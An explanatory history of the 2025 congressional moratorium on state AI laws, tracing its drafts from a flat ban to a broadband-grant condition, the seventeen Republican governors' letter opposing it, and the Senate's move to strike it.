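# The 2025 Republican governors' letter and the defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws

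## What the moratorium would have done and how its text changed

The moratorium on state AI laws was a provision in President Donald Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. As first written, it would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May with the moratorium included. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it, and four days later the Senate did so by a vote of 99 to 1. By then, the provision had changed over several drafts from a flat ban to a condition on a grant, and people argued about the size of that grant until the end.

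Congress can override, or preempt, state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause places valid federal law above it. An ordinary bill preempting state AI laws would have needed 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. They instead used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars provisions without a real budgetary purpose from such bills. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule, and the presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, at the time Elizabeth MacDonough. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The vice president may overrule the parliamentarian, but according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), nobody had done that in 50 years. For most of June, the fate of state AI laws therefore depended on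 whether a promise not to enforce them counted as a budget provision.

### Where the idea came from and the case for it

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024. One of his models was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Thierer wanted a similar pause for AI so that lawmakers could learn which problems needed new rules before writing them. His plan would have restrained both new federal mandates and new state ones, and it called for exceptions in fields such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The House provision bound only the states and had no exceptions by field. Thierer wrote none of the provision's language, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

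Industry had asked for similar measures, though most of its requests differed somewhat from the moratorium. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the requests that companies sent to the Trump administration in early 2025. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked for preemption. Google wanted it paired with a national framework, and OpenAI wanted a purely voluntary framework. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models, to last until national standards existed. The moratorium in Congress came with no such standards. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing," became one of its main defenders in the House.

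The supporters' case in 2025 was largely about cost. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of the year, the great majority of them in the states. Bills then pending in New York and Illinois would each have imposed separate reporting and outside audit requirements on AI developers. Supporters argued that if all fifty states did the same, the burden would fall hardest on small firms, which cannot spread legal costs as Google can. They also argued that a pause would not leave people unprotected, because consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law would still apply to AI.

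Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio defended the moratorium by appealing to Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) quotes him as saying, "AI doesn't understand state borders." Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, mainly cited competition with China. The committee's one-page brief, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, argued that the United States risked losing its lead unless Congress acted soon, and that no single state should set the rules for everyone.

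Supporters often called the state laws "conflicting", but this was the weak part of their case. When Obsolete's writer asked for two state AI laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the pro-moratorium Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no such pair. Complying with 57 definitions still costs money, so the argument about cost holds. The argument from precedent is harder to judge. Frazier and Thierer are right that in 1998 Congress preempted state taxes without replacing them with a federal tax, but that law removed only one kind of tax, while the moratorium would have suspended regulation of a technology across nearly every field that uses it.

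### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first version of the moratorium on May 11, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. The same section would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the ban was on enforcement, it would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones. It would also have covered much more than chatbots, since it defined an "automated decision system" as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace human decisions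 or materially influence them.

Then came the exceptions, which take some untangling. A state could go on enforcing a law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI, or to streamline things like permits, zoning and procurement so as to help its adoption.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling, liability, taxes and so on) unless federal law imposed the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
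- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", but Frazier and Thierer treated them as separate exemptions, so that a general consumer protection law would survive by meeting the second alone. A state's ordinary ban on deceptive selling treats AI like everything else and charges no fee, but it was not passed to help AI spread. On a literal reading, it therefore fails the first condition and would not be exempt. The state would have to argue that the ban does not "regulate" AI at all, and the bill did not define that word. Obernolte said that states would stay free to apply consumer protection laws that do not single out AI, and a court might well have agreed. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, though Frazier and Thierer concede that lawyers dispute whether the presumption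 holds where Congress preempts expressly.

The version that the House passed on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, exempted state criminal laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the committee added this exemption late, after talks with consumer protection groups, partly to protect the enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material. The exemption covered a provision only "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. If a deepfake law created both a crime and a right to sue, the moratorium would therefore probably have blocked the lawsuits but still allowed prosecutions.

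### Cruz's funding condition

The House text had an obvious problem with the Senate's Byrd rule. Under that rule, a provision fails if it has no effect on the budget, or if the effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The section containing the ban also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to buy software, but neither depended on the other, because the department could spend the money whatever the states did. Supporters could answer that a uniform national market would raise growth and so tax revenue, but that effect on the budget would be plainly incidental.

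On June 5 Cruz released a new version that moved the moratorium into the law governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42.45 billion for extending internet access. The text, printed in full in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD grants on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. States that enforced AI laws could not receive the money. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. The theory was that the provision might pass as a condition on a grant, which is part of federal spending, whereas a ban alone costs the Treasury nothing.

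Cruz's text dropped the exemption for criminal penalties and loosened the one for generally applicable laws, which no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems the same way to qualify. It still barred every state eligible for BEAD, which meant all of them, from enforcing AI laws, whether or not the state took the new money. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the measure, judged this draft so close to the House's that it was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule.

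A further revision closed that gap. According to the text reported by Axios (2025), it applied the ban only to states for which the government committed BEAD money after the bill became law, and it renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". MacDonough cleared this version on the weekend of June 21. Broadband Breakfast dates the announcement to Saturday the 21st, while Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* dates the ruling to the 22nd. Few people had expected her to approve it. Jason Van Beek, who had been a Senate aide for two decades and was now lobbying against the moratorium, told Obsolete that he was shocked.

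### What one new dollar would have put at risk

Cruz published the revised text on June 25 and described it as optional. States would share the $500 million, less $25 million for negotiating bulk-purchase terms with AI suppliers. According to the committee's brief, a state would have to pause its AI rules for ten years "if - and only if" it chose to take some of the money. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text put all $42.45 billion at stake. Her staff used Utah as their example.

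Utah had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. The federal government had already "obligated" the money, or legally committed it to Utah, but Utah had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cable.

If Utah turned down the new money and kept enforcing its disclosure law, nothing would happen, on Cruz's account. Cantwell's staff saw three risks. Utah would have to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause. The text also barred obligating money "for expenditures of" a state or "any other subgrantee" out of compliance, which could freeze the $317 million before it reached the cable companies. And the Commerce Department could withdraw the money and offer it again with the pause attached. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the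 Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, read the pause more narrowly, as binding only states that accepted new funds. On their reading, a state that refused would be at risk only if the department first withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, because any replacement would carry the condition.

If Utah had accepted one dollar of the new money and then enforced its disclosure law, it could have lost both that dollar and its earlier $317 million, even if the breach was unintended. Bullock and Arnold agreed with Cantwell on this point. The draft let the department withdraw "grant funds awarded to" a state that broke the pause, with no limit on when the state had received the funds or which appropriation they came from. If the department had split the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have risked $317 million for a grant of less than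 $4 million.

Cruz's office replied that all the old money was already obligated and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new $500 million (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). That is a fair reply to the claim that the condition attached to old grants automatically, but it does not address the power of withdrawal, which exists to take back money already obligated. The Institute's lawyers were not certain of winning in court. In a June 26 memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) called their reading the most likely outcome.

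The same memo warned that private companies might be able to sue to block state AI laws, whatever the Commerce Department did. The draft forbade participating states to enforce AI laws and did not make loss of funds the only penalty. Courts had let private companies sue under similar wording in the federal airline deregulation law, so an AI company facing Utah's disclosure rule could perhaps have persuaded a judge to block it. Arnold and Bullock thought this was a Byrd rule problem too, because a third party's right to sue is hardly a condition of a grant.

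This affected some states more than others. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which stood to receive similar amounts of BEAD money. The money equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 percent of New York's. Rural states, many of them Republican, had the most reason to want a federal grant and would have been hurt most by a mistake about its terms. In many of them, the governor alone could have accepted the deal and bound successors to it for years.

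The dispute over money reopened the procedural question. Cruz and Cantwell met MacDonough on the night of June 25, and the next day Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian wanted the provision rewritten. Her account was uncertain ("I don't know what they said," she added), and Cruz's office refused to discuss private consultations, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*. A new ruling and a new text followed on June 27, the day of the governors' letter. Senate Democrats said the provision complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled.

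The revised moratorium was more or less voluntary for a state that refused the new money. The Center for American Progress, which had criticized the earlier draft at length, acknowledged that the new one fixed nearly every problem it had raised. But a state that accepted any of the new money was no safer than before. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported on June 30 that the Commerce Department could still withdraw that state's BEAD money if the state then broke the pause. Cruz's office did not deny this, but said that only states taking the extra money ran that risk.

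Once the provision had cleared the Byrd rule, senators needed a simple majority on the floor to remove it. If all 47 Democrats voted to strike it, they would need four Republican votes.

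## What the governors' letter said and who signed it

On June 27, the Republican governors (2025) wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, both fellow Republicans. They began by praising Trump's bill for cutting taxes, moving people off welfare and helping secure the border. They then objected to "one small portion" of the bill and asked the two leaders to strip it out before the bill reached the president's desk. They made no other request in the letter, which is about 500 words long.

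Sanders, who was White House press secretary in Trump's first term, criticized the provision that week but not Trump. In *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, a column for the Washington Post, she called the moratorium a very small part of a good bill and blamed Congress for adding it. On June 26 she told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that "we simply cannot wait 10 years" to ban AI child pornography, as Adams (2025) reported in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*. AlterNet's *'Takes away states' power'* (2025) quotes her X post from the same morning, in which she said that Congress was "burying" the provision and that she wanted America to beat China. She also praised the Republicans who were "fighting back", including Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

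Much of the letter repeats Sanders's column word for word, and most of the cuts make it more tactful. The letter, addressed to the leaders of Congress, omits her prediction that Congress would be "paralyzed by industry lobbying" and her complaint about its "glacial" pace in protecting children from social media. It also omits her praise for Hawley and Blackburn, and her claim that states like Arkansas would be unable to ban AI child pornography for a decade.

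### The governors' arguments

The governors' main complaint was that the moratorium would undo what states had already done. They cited Utah's disclosure law and Arkansas laws on copyright, the use of a person's likeness and sexually explicit AI images. They wrote that the provision would keep such protections "from going into effect for ten years". That wording fit Arkansas's copyright law better than Utah's disclosure law. The Arkansas law was due to take effect on August 5, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act Regarding the Ownership of Model Training and Content*, but Utah's had been in force for more than a year, and the moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing it.

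In the meantime, the governors wrote, people would be waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". This was their strongest point, because it applied to every draft of the moratorium. Congress had, however, already addressed one of the harms on their list. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Cruz was its lead sponsor. The governors did not mention the Act.

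The governors also objected that Congress was acting "without a thoughtful public debate". This was a fair criticism of the process, because the provision was in a bill about taxes and the border, under a procedure that limits Senate debate to 20 hours, and neither chamber had voted on it separately. But the word "burying" wrongly implies secrecy, since the provision had been public for nearly seven weeks by then and many people had argued about it.

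The governors wrote that taking away the states' right to regulate AI was "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned", and they asked Congress to let states be "laboratories of democracy". The laboratory idea is usually traced to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a single state could try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of the moratorium doubted that AI laws met that condition. Johnson, who described himself as "a fierce guardian of states' rights", feared that California would end up setting the national standard, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Temporary Pause of State AI Laws Clears Procedural Hurdle* (2025). If a company changes its product everywhere to satisfy California, California's experiment also affects Arkansas. The letter didn't answer this objection, but the objection is weak against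 the laws the governors cited, because a company can show a notice to customers in Utah without changing anything it sells in Ohio.

On China, the governors agreed that AI was "the next front in industrial competition" and pointed to state bans on Chinese-affiliated companies owning farmland as proof that they took the contest seriously. They argued that America should not sacrifice the health, safety and prosperity of its people to win it. This does not really answer the argument by the moratorium's supporters that state rules would slow American companies down. The governors asserted that their laws protected people while encouraging AI's growth, but offered no evidence about growth. The moratorium's supporters mostly cited the number of state bills, which does not show that a law like Utah's had held anyone back.

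All the harms in the letter are familiar: misuse of people's images, deception of consumers, unfairness and disruption to jobs. The governors did not mention catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The moratorium did threaten bills about the most advanced models. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, named California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's proposed RAISE Act as the kind of legislation that both the House and Senate versions would have curbed. But none of the seventeen governors' states had such a law to defend, and the governors endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance".

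### Would the moratorium have blocked the laws they cited?

The governors wrote as though the moratorium would block every law they listed. Under the supporters' reading of the exceptions, they were almost certainly right about Utah's and probably wrong about the three from Arkansas, although Arkansas might have had to go to court to establish that its laws were exempt. Under a literal reading of the House text, the Arkansas laws would have been at risk too.

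Utah Governor Spencer Cox signed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in 2024. The act requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI without being asked, and others to disclose it only if a consumer asks. It also sets civil liability for breaches of consumer protection law that involve AI. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely void the law, and Cantwell (2025) agreed in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The moratorium's exception for laws that treat AI like everything else probably could not have saved the disclosure rule, because the rule applies only to AI.

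**Act 977, on child sexual abuse material.** Of the four acts, this should have been the safest from the moratorium. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), which became Act 977, extended existing criminal offences to any image that an ordinary person would take for a real child, including images made with AI. It excludes drawings and cartoons. The House exemption for criminal penalties would have covered it. Cruz had dropped that exemption, but there was still a good argument that the act was generally applicable, because it forbids the same conduct whether the image came from a camera or an AI model. It also targets people who make, sell or keep the images, and protects online services that generate them in good-faith safety tests.

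Sanders's most alarming claim, that the moratorium would stop Arkansas from banning AI child pornography for ten years, was probably false. Even Cantwell, one of the moratorium's chief opponents, wrote that it would not preempt state criminal penalties for spreading AI deepfakes. In any case, federal law has since 2003 banned computer-generated child pornography that is indistinguishable from images of real children.

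Since 2016, Arkansas law has let people control the commercial use of their image and voice. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), which became Act 159, amended the law's definitions of "likeness", "photograph" and "voice" to include those generated by AI. An advertiser who uses a singer's face without permission is liable whether the picture is a photograph, a painting or AI-generated.

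Arkansas's Act 159 looks like a generally applicable law, but that was arguable. Haykel rated a similar Tennessee law, the ELVIS Act, as only possibly at risk, because nobody knew whether a court would consider the whole statute or just the amendment, which is about AI. Arkansas would have faced the same question but had a better case, because Tennessee also banned distributing software whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission, and Act 159 did not.

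Act 927 is the hardest of these laws to classify under the moratorium. Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1876* (2025), a person who prompts a generative AI tool owns what it produces, and a person who supplies the training data owns the resulting model unless a contract has transferred it. Employers own what their staff make with AI on the job. The law concerns only AI, so it could not count as generally applicable. However, the moratorium also exempted laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, and a rule about who owns a model does not require its developer to build or disclose anything.

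If a newspaper paid a company to train a chatbot on its archive, and their contract did not mention ownership, Act 927 would give the model to the newspaper. The company could plausibly argue that Arkansas was regulating an AI model. The state would probably have won, though this is less certain than for the other two laws. Federal copyright law already overrides equivalent state rights, and it may threaten Act 927 more than the moratorium did.

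The governors had better examples available. Cantwell's list of laws that states could no longer enforce included a Montana law letting candidates sue over election deepfakes and the right of consumers in Montana, Nebraska and Tennessee to opt out of automated profiling. The governors of all three states signed the letter.

Still, the laws at greatest risk mostly came from elsewhere. Haykel examined sixteen state laws and judged six likely to be void. Only Utah's had a Republican lead sponsor; the others came from California, Colorado and Illinois. Haykel picked these laws as illustrations, so the proportion is weak evidence, but Cruz's office was making much the same point to Republican senators. His spokeswoman, Macarena Martinez, asked whether they wanted their constituents to live under the mandates of California and Colorado. She said the provision contained "no prohibition against a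 state's generally applicable law" on privacy or child sexual abuse material, as Adams (2025) reported in *Budget Bill's Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States' Ire*.

Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote on June 26 that the broad definitions still created "too much risk" for the ELVIS Act and the state's privacy law. His claim is more defensible than the one in the letter, because a state can object to a provision that would land it in court even if it does not expect to lose.

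### The missing broadband money

The governors described the moratorium as a flat ban, although Cruz had made it a condition of broadband grants three weeks earlier. The word "broadband" does not appear in the letter. No draft went as far as the governors' claim that Congress would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way".

The governors can be defended on some points. The House had passed a flat ban, and its Speaker was one of the letter's two recipients. A state that took the new money would also have been under something close to a ban, perhaps one that private companies could enforce. And the Trump administration spoke as if the measure would bind every state. On the day Cruz called it optional, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran the broadband program, posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". The Center for American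 Progress pointed out that it could hardly do that unless every state complied.

The omission weakens the letter where the governors accuse Congress of taking away their powers. Cruz could reply that a governor who disliked the terms was free to turn down the money. The rest of their case would still hold, since Congress had no federal rules to offer and had put the measure in a tax bill. But the governors also passed up an argument that suited them, because many of them ran the rural states that had the most to lose from the condition. California, as Adams noted, has an annual budget of about $327 billion and could afford to lose its $1.9 billion in broadband funding. It would probably keep its AI laws while poorer states suspended theirs, which is close to the opposite of what Cruz's office was promising.

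The governors never explained why they left the money out. Cruz's text changed twice that week, so any argument about its exact terms could have been outdated within a day. They may also have been reluctant to antagonize the Commerce Department, which still had to approve their final broadband plans and, according to the Center for American Progress, had already revoked its approval of three states' plans. Or they may have left it out simply because most of the letter's text came from Sanders's column, which was about a ban.

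### Who signed and who did not

Besides Sanders, the signatories were Kay Ivey of Alabama, Mike Dunleavy of Alaska, Brian Kemp of Georgia, Brad Little of Idaho, Kim Reynolds of Iowa, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Mike Kehoe of Missouri, Greg Gianforte of Montana, Jim Pillen of Nebraska, Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, Henry McMaster of South Carolina, Larry Rhoden of South Dakota, Bill Lee of Tennessee, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mark Gordon of Wyoming. Thune, of South Dakota, and Johnson, of Louisiana, each heard from their own state's governor. The Republican Governors Association also publicised the letter.

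Ten of the 27 Republican governors at the time did not sign: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Mike Braun of Indiana, Tate Reeves of Mississippi, Joe Lombardo of Nevada, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, Mike DeWine of Ohio, Greg Abbott of Texas, Phil Scott of Vermont, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia and Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia. None seems to have given a public reason. Sanders's office announced who had signed but not whom she had asked, so some of the ten may never have seen a draft.

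The governors of Texas and Virginia did not sign, although both states had AI laws to protect. Regulatory Oversight counted Texas among only four states with a general AI governance law, and Virginia had just passed a law against using AI-generated content for fraud or defamation. Abbott may have been unwilling to oppose Cruz, a senator from his own state, but that is a guess.

DeSantis, at least, opposed the moratorium. While the provision was still in the Senate bill, he told a press conference that it would hinder states' ability to regulate AI, as Green reported in *DeSantis opposes proposed AI restrictions in new Senate bill*. He held that position in late 2025, when he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida and wrote that he opposed "stripping Florida of our ability to legislate", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states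 to defer*. At least eighteen of the 27 Republican governors therefore opposed the moratorium before the Senate voted on it.

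## How the Senate came to vote 99–1

Several Republican senators openly opposed the moratorium before the governors wrote their letter on June 27. On Wednesday, June 25, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sent Thune a letter opposing the moratorium. Josh Hawley also signed it, according to people who spoke anonymously to The Texas Tribune. Rand Paul of Kentucky did too, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

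On June 24 Hawley had told Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, that he would go to the Senate floor if leaders did not remove the provision first. Paul told the Tribune on June 26 that he would support an amendment to remove it. The Tribune also listed Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the firmest opponents, and John Cornyn of Texas was worried about the effect on his state's new AI law. If Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson all voted to remove the provision, the Democrats would have the four Republicans they needed. But criticizing part of a president's bill is easier than voting to remove it, and Blackburn, who led the group, was still bargaining with Cruz.

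Blackburn had spent that week pitching Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions for certain laws. On Friday, June 27, her office told Axios that the talks had failed and that she would offer an amendment to strike the whole provision. By Sunday night they had a deal.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

The compromise of June 29 cut the pause from ten years to five and rewrote the exemption for generally applicable laws. The new text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), covered laws such as those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". These laws could still apply to AI if they did so "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

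The wording on voice and likeness was included for Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Governor Bill Lee had signed the act in March 2024. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, the country music industry had championed the act, and the compromise was meant to protect it. That Sunday evening, Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI published a commentary arguing that the compromise would probably fail to do so.

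Suppose Tennessee had accepted some of the new broadband money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company whose software clones singers' voices. The company would argue that the pause forbids this, and Tennessee would answer that laws protecting a person's voice are exempt. The company would then cite the condition about burden at the end of the sentence listing the exemptions, and the court would have to decide which of the listed laws the condition applies to. It comes straight after the last item, "a body of common law", which means the rules that judges develop case by case. If the condition limits only common law, the pause would not block the ELVIS Act.

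Bullock and Arnold thought the condition limited every law on the list. A comma separates the condition from the common law item, which suggests that it applies to the earlier items too. They also thought it made little sense to apply the condition only to common law, which is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI more than anything else. The ELVIS Act would therefore have to meet the condition, and they expected it to fail. The act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and what they produce, so AI companies would bear nearly all of the burden.

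Tennessee could reasonably have replied that Congress would hardly mention laws about voices and then void the best-known one, and that courts dislike readings that leave words without effect. But on the lawyers' reading the words would still have had an effect, since they would have protected likeness laws that treat a painted portrait and an AI image alike, as Arkansas's does. Bullock and Arnold accepted that other readings were possible. They also made the more practical point that companies could probably sue to block enforcement, so Tennessee would have had to defend the act in court even if it eventually won.

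The condition also narrowed the exemption for some laws that Blackburn had not been trying to protect. Earlier drafts exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how much they burdened AI. Under the compromise, a general data protection or facial recognition law could lose its exemption if a court found that it burdened AI disproportionately. The five-year limit was a real concession by Cruz, but the new exemption may have been worse for the states than the one it replaced.

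Cantwell attacked the same clause in a Senate Commerce Committee press release. She argued, for example, that the pause would block a 1981 Arkansas law against telemarketing with automatic diallers, which is not generally applicable because it treats calls placed by a machine differently from calls placed by a person. She also warned that states, school districts and parents suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on put no undue burden on the companies' algorithms. The text did not say who had to prove this, though a company facing such a suit would certainly have raised the issue. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

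The compromise also left standing the Commerce Department's power to take back older BEAD money from a participating state that broke the pause.

### Monday, June 30

The Senate met at 9 a.m. to begin the vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes before the final vote on a reconciliation bill. That morning's Punchbowl News newsletter, *Up next for the Senate*, described the AI provision as a floor problem that Republicans "might have solved". If Blackburn stayed with Cruz and only Hawley and Paul defected, opponents would have 49 votes.

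Advocacy groups spent the day trying to break up the deal. "This new language fixes nothing," said J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which wanted states to keep their rules on self-driving cars, opposed the compromise by name in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a set of statements collected by Cantwell's staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected so many lawsuits over "burden" that they could produce a new patchwork of rules, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The trade group TechNet took the other side and praised Congress's progress.

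The loudest opposition came from Trump's own supporters. Tina Nguyen of The Verge reconstructed the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled because Blackburn had accepted the deal, but Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original. They and their guests then spent hours on air denouncing what they called an "AI amnesty" and urging listeners to contact their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts, figures that come only from him.

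Bannon also phoned Blackburn that morning. By his account, he told her that his audience would back her and that she need not compromise. By 2 p.m. a lobbyist had heard that she would move to strike the provision after all. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was telling reporters that she had not. Blackburn confirmed at about 8 p.m. that she had abandoned it. Her spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, later disputed that Bannon had persuaded Blackburn.

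Blackburn gave a different reason in a statement published by Axios. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She was therefore willing to let Congress override the states once it had its own rules to replace theirs. Her complaint about the lack of federal rules was close to the governors' best argument, though on Sunday she had been ready to accept a five-year moratorium without those rules in return for the exemptions.

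### Fifty-one votes

Blackburn and Cantwell had already worked together against the moratorium, holding an online event on June 18 with the attorneys general of their two states. On June 30 Cantwell first introduced an amendment to strip the provision with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, then introduced the same amendment with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She and Blackburn filed it at about 9 p.m. as amendment 2814, whose entire text was "Strike section 40012."

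The provision was already in the bill, so a tie would have kept it there. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the 47 Democrats to 50, one vote short of removing it. A few hours later, an amendment to remove a school voucher programme failed in a 50–50 tie, although three Republicans had voted for it.

Susan Collins of Maine supplied the missing vote. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) lists her as a sponsor of the amendment with Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey. The Congressional Record shows that Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also became a cosponsor, but does not give the hour. That made 52 votes, or 53 if Johnson kept his position from the week before.

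Cruz told a reporter at about 10 p.m. that "the night is young". His best hope was Trump, who could have turned the vote into a test of loyalty. Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Supporters of the moratorium wanted him to say so publicly, while Davis urged the president's staff to keep him out of it. Nguyen reports a rumour that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m. None came, and by 3 a.m. it was clear he would stay silent. It isn't known whether Davis's calls contributed to his silence. Trump may have had little reason to spend effort on one clause when the whole bill was about to pass by a single vote.

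Republican leaders also had to consider whether the bill could pass the House again. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for it in May, when it passed by one vote, but admitted on June 3 that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She said she would vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium still in it.

It was uncertain whether Greene would carry out her threat, and Punchbowl assumed on June 30 that Trump "can and will flip her". The House passed the final bill 218–214 on July 3, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. If Greene alone had switched, the bill would still have passed 217–215. If one more Republican had joined her, the vote would have been 216–216, and a tied vote fails in the House. Senators could not have known the final margin, and any quarrel with the House threatened Trump's July 4 deadline. Her threat gave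 leaders a reason to drop the provision, but it did not supply any of the 51 votes in the Senate.

### What senators said and how they voted

Cruz rose at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log (2025), though the Congressional Record files the debate under June 30 because the Senate had not adjourned. He called up the compromise, complained that the other side had backed out of it, and withdrew it. "In this body, your word is your currency," he said. He claimed that the deal would have "passed easily" but that "outside interests" had opposed it. He named communist China, California Governor Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and transgender groups.

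His list included no Republicans. It left out Bannon, Davis and the seventeen governors, although Republican defections had beaten him. His claim that the deal would have passed easily is also doubtful. If Blackburn had kept her word but Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski had all voted to strike, the provision would still have lost, 51 to 49. Collins and Murkowski might have stayed with their party if Blackburn had.

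Cruz then said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out together and the clerk records no names.

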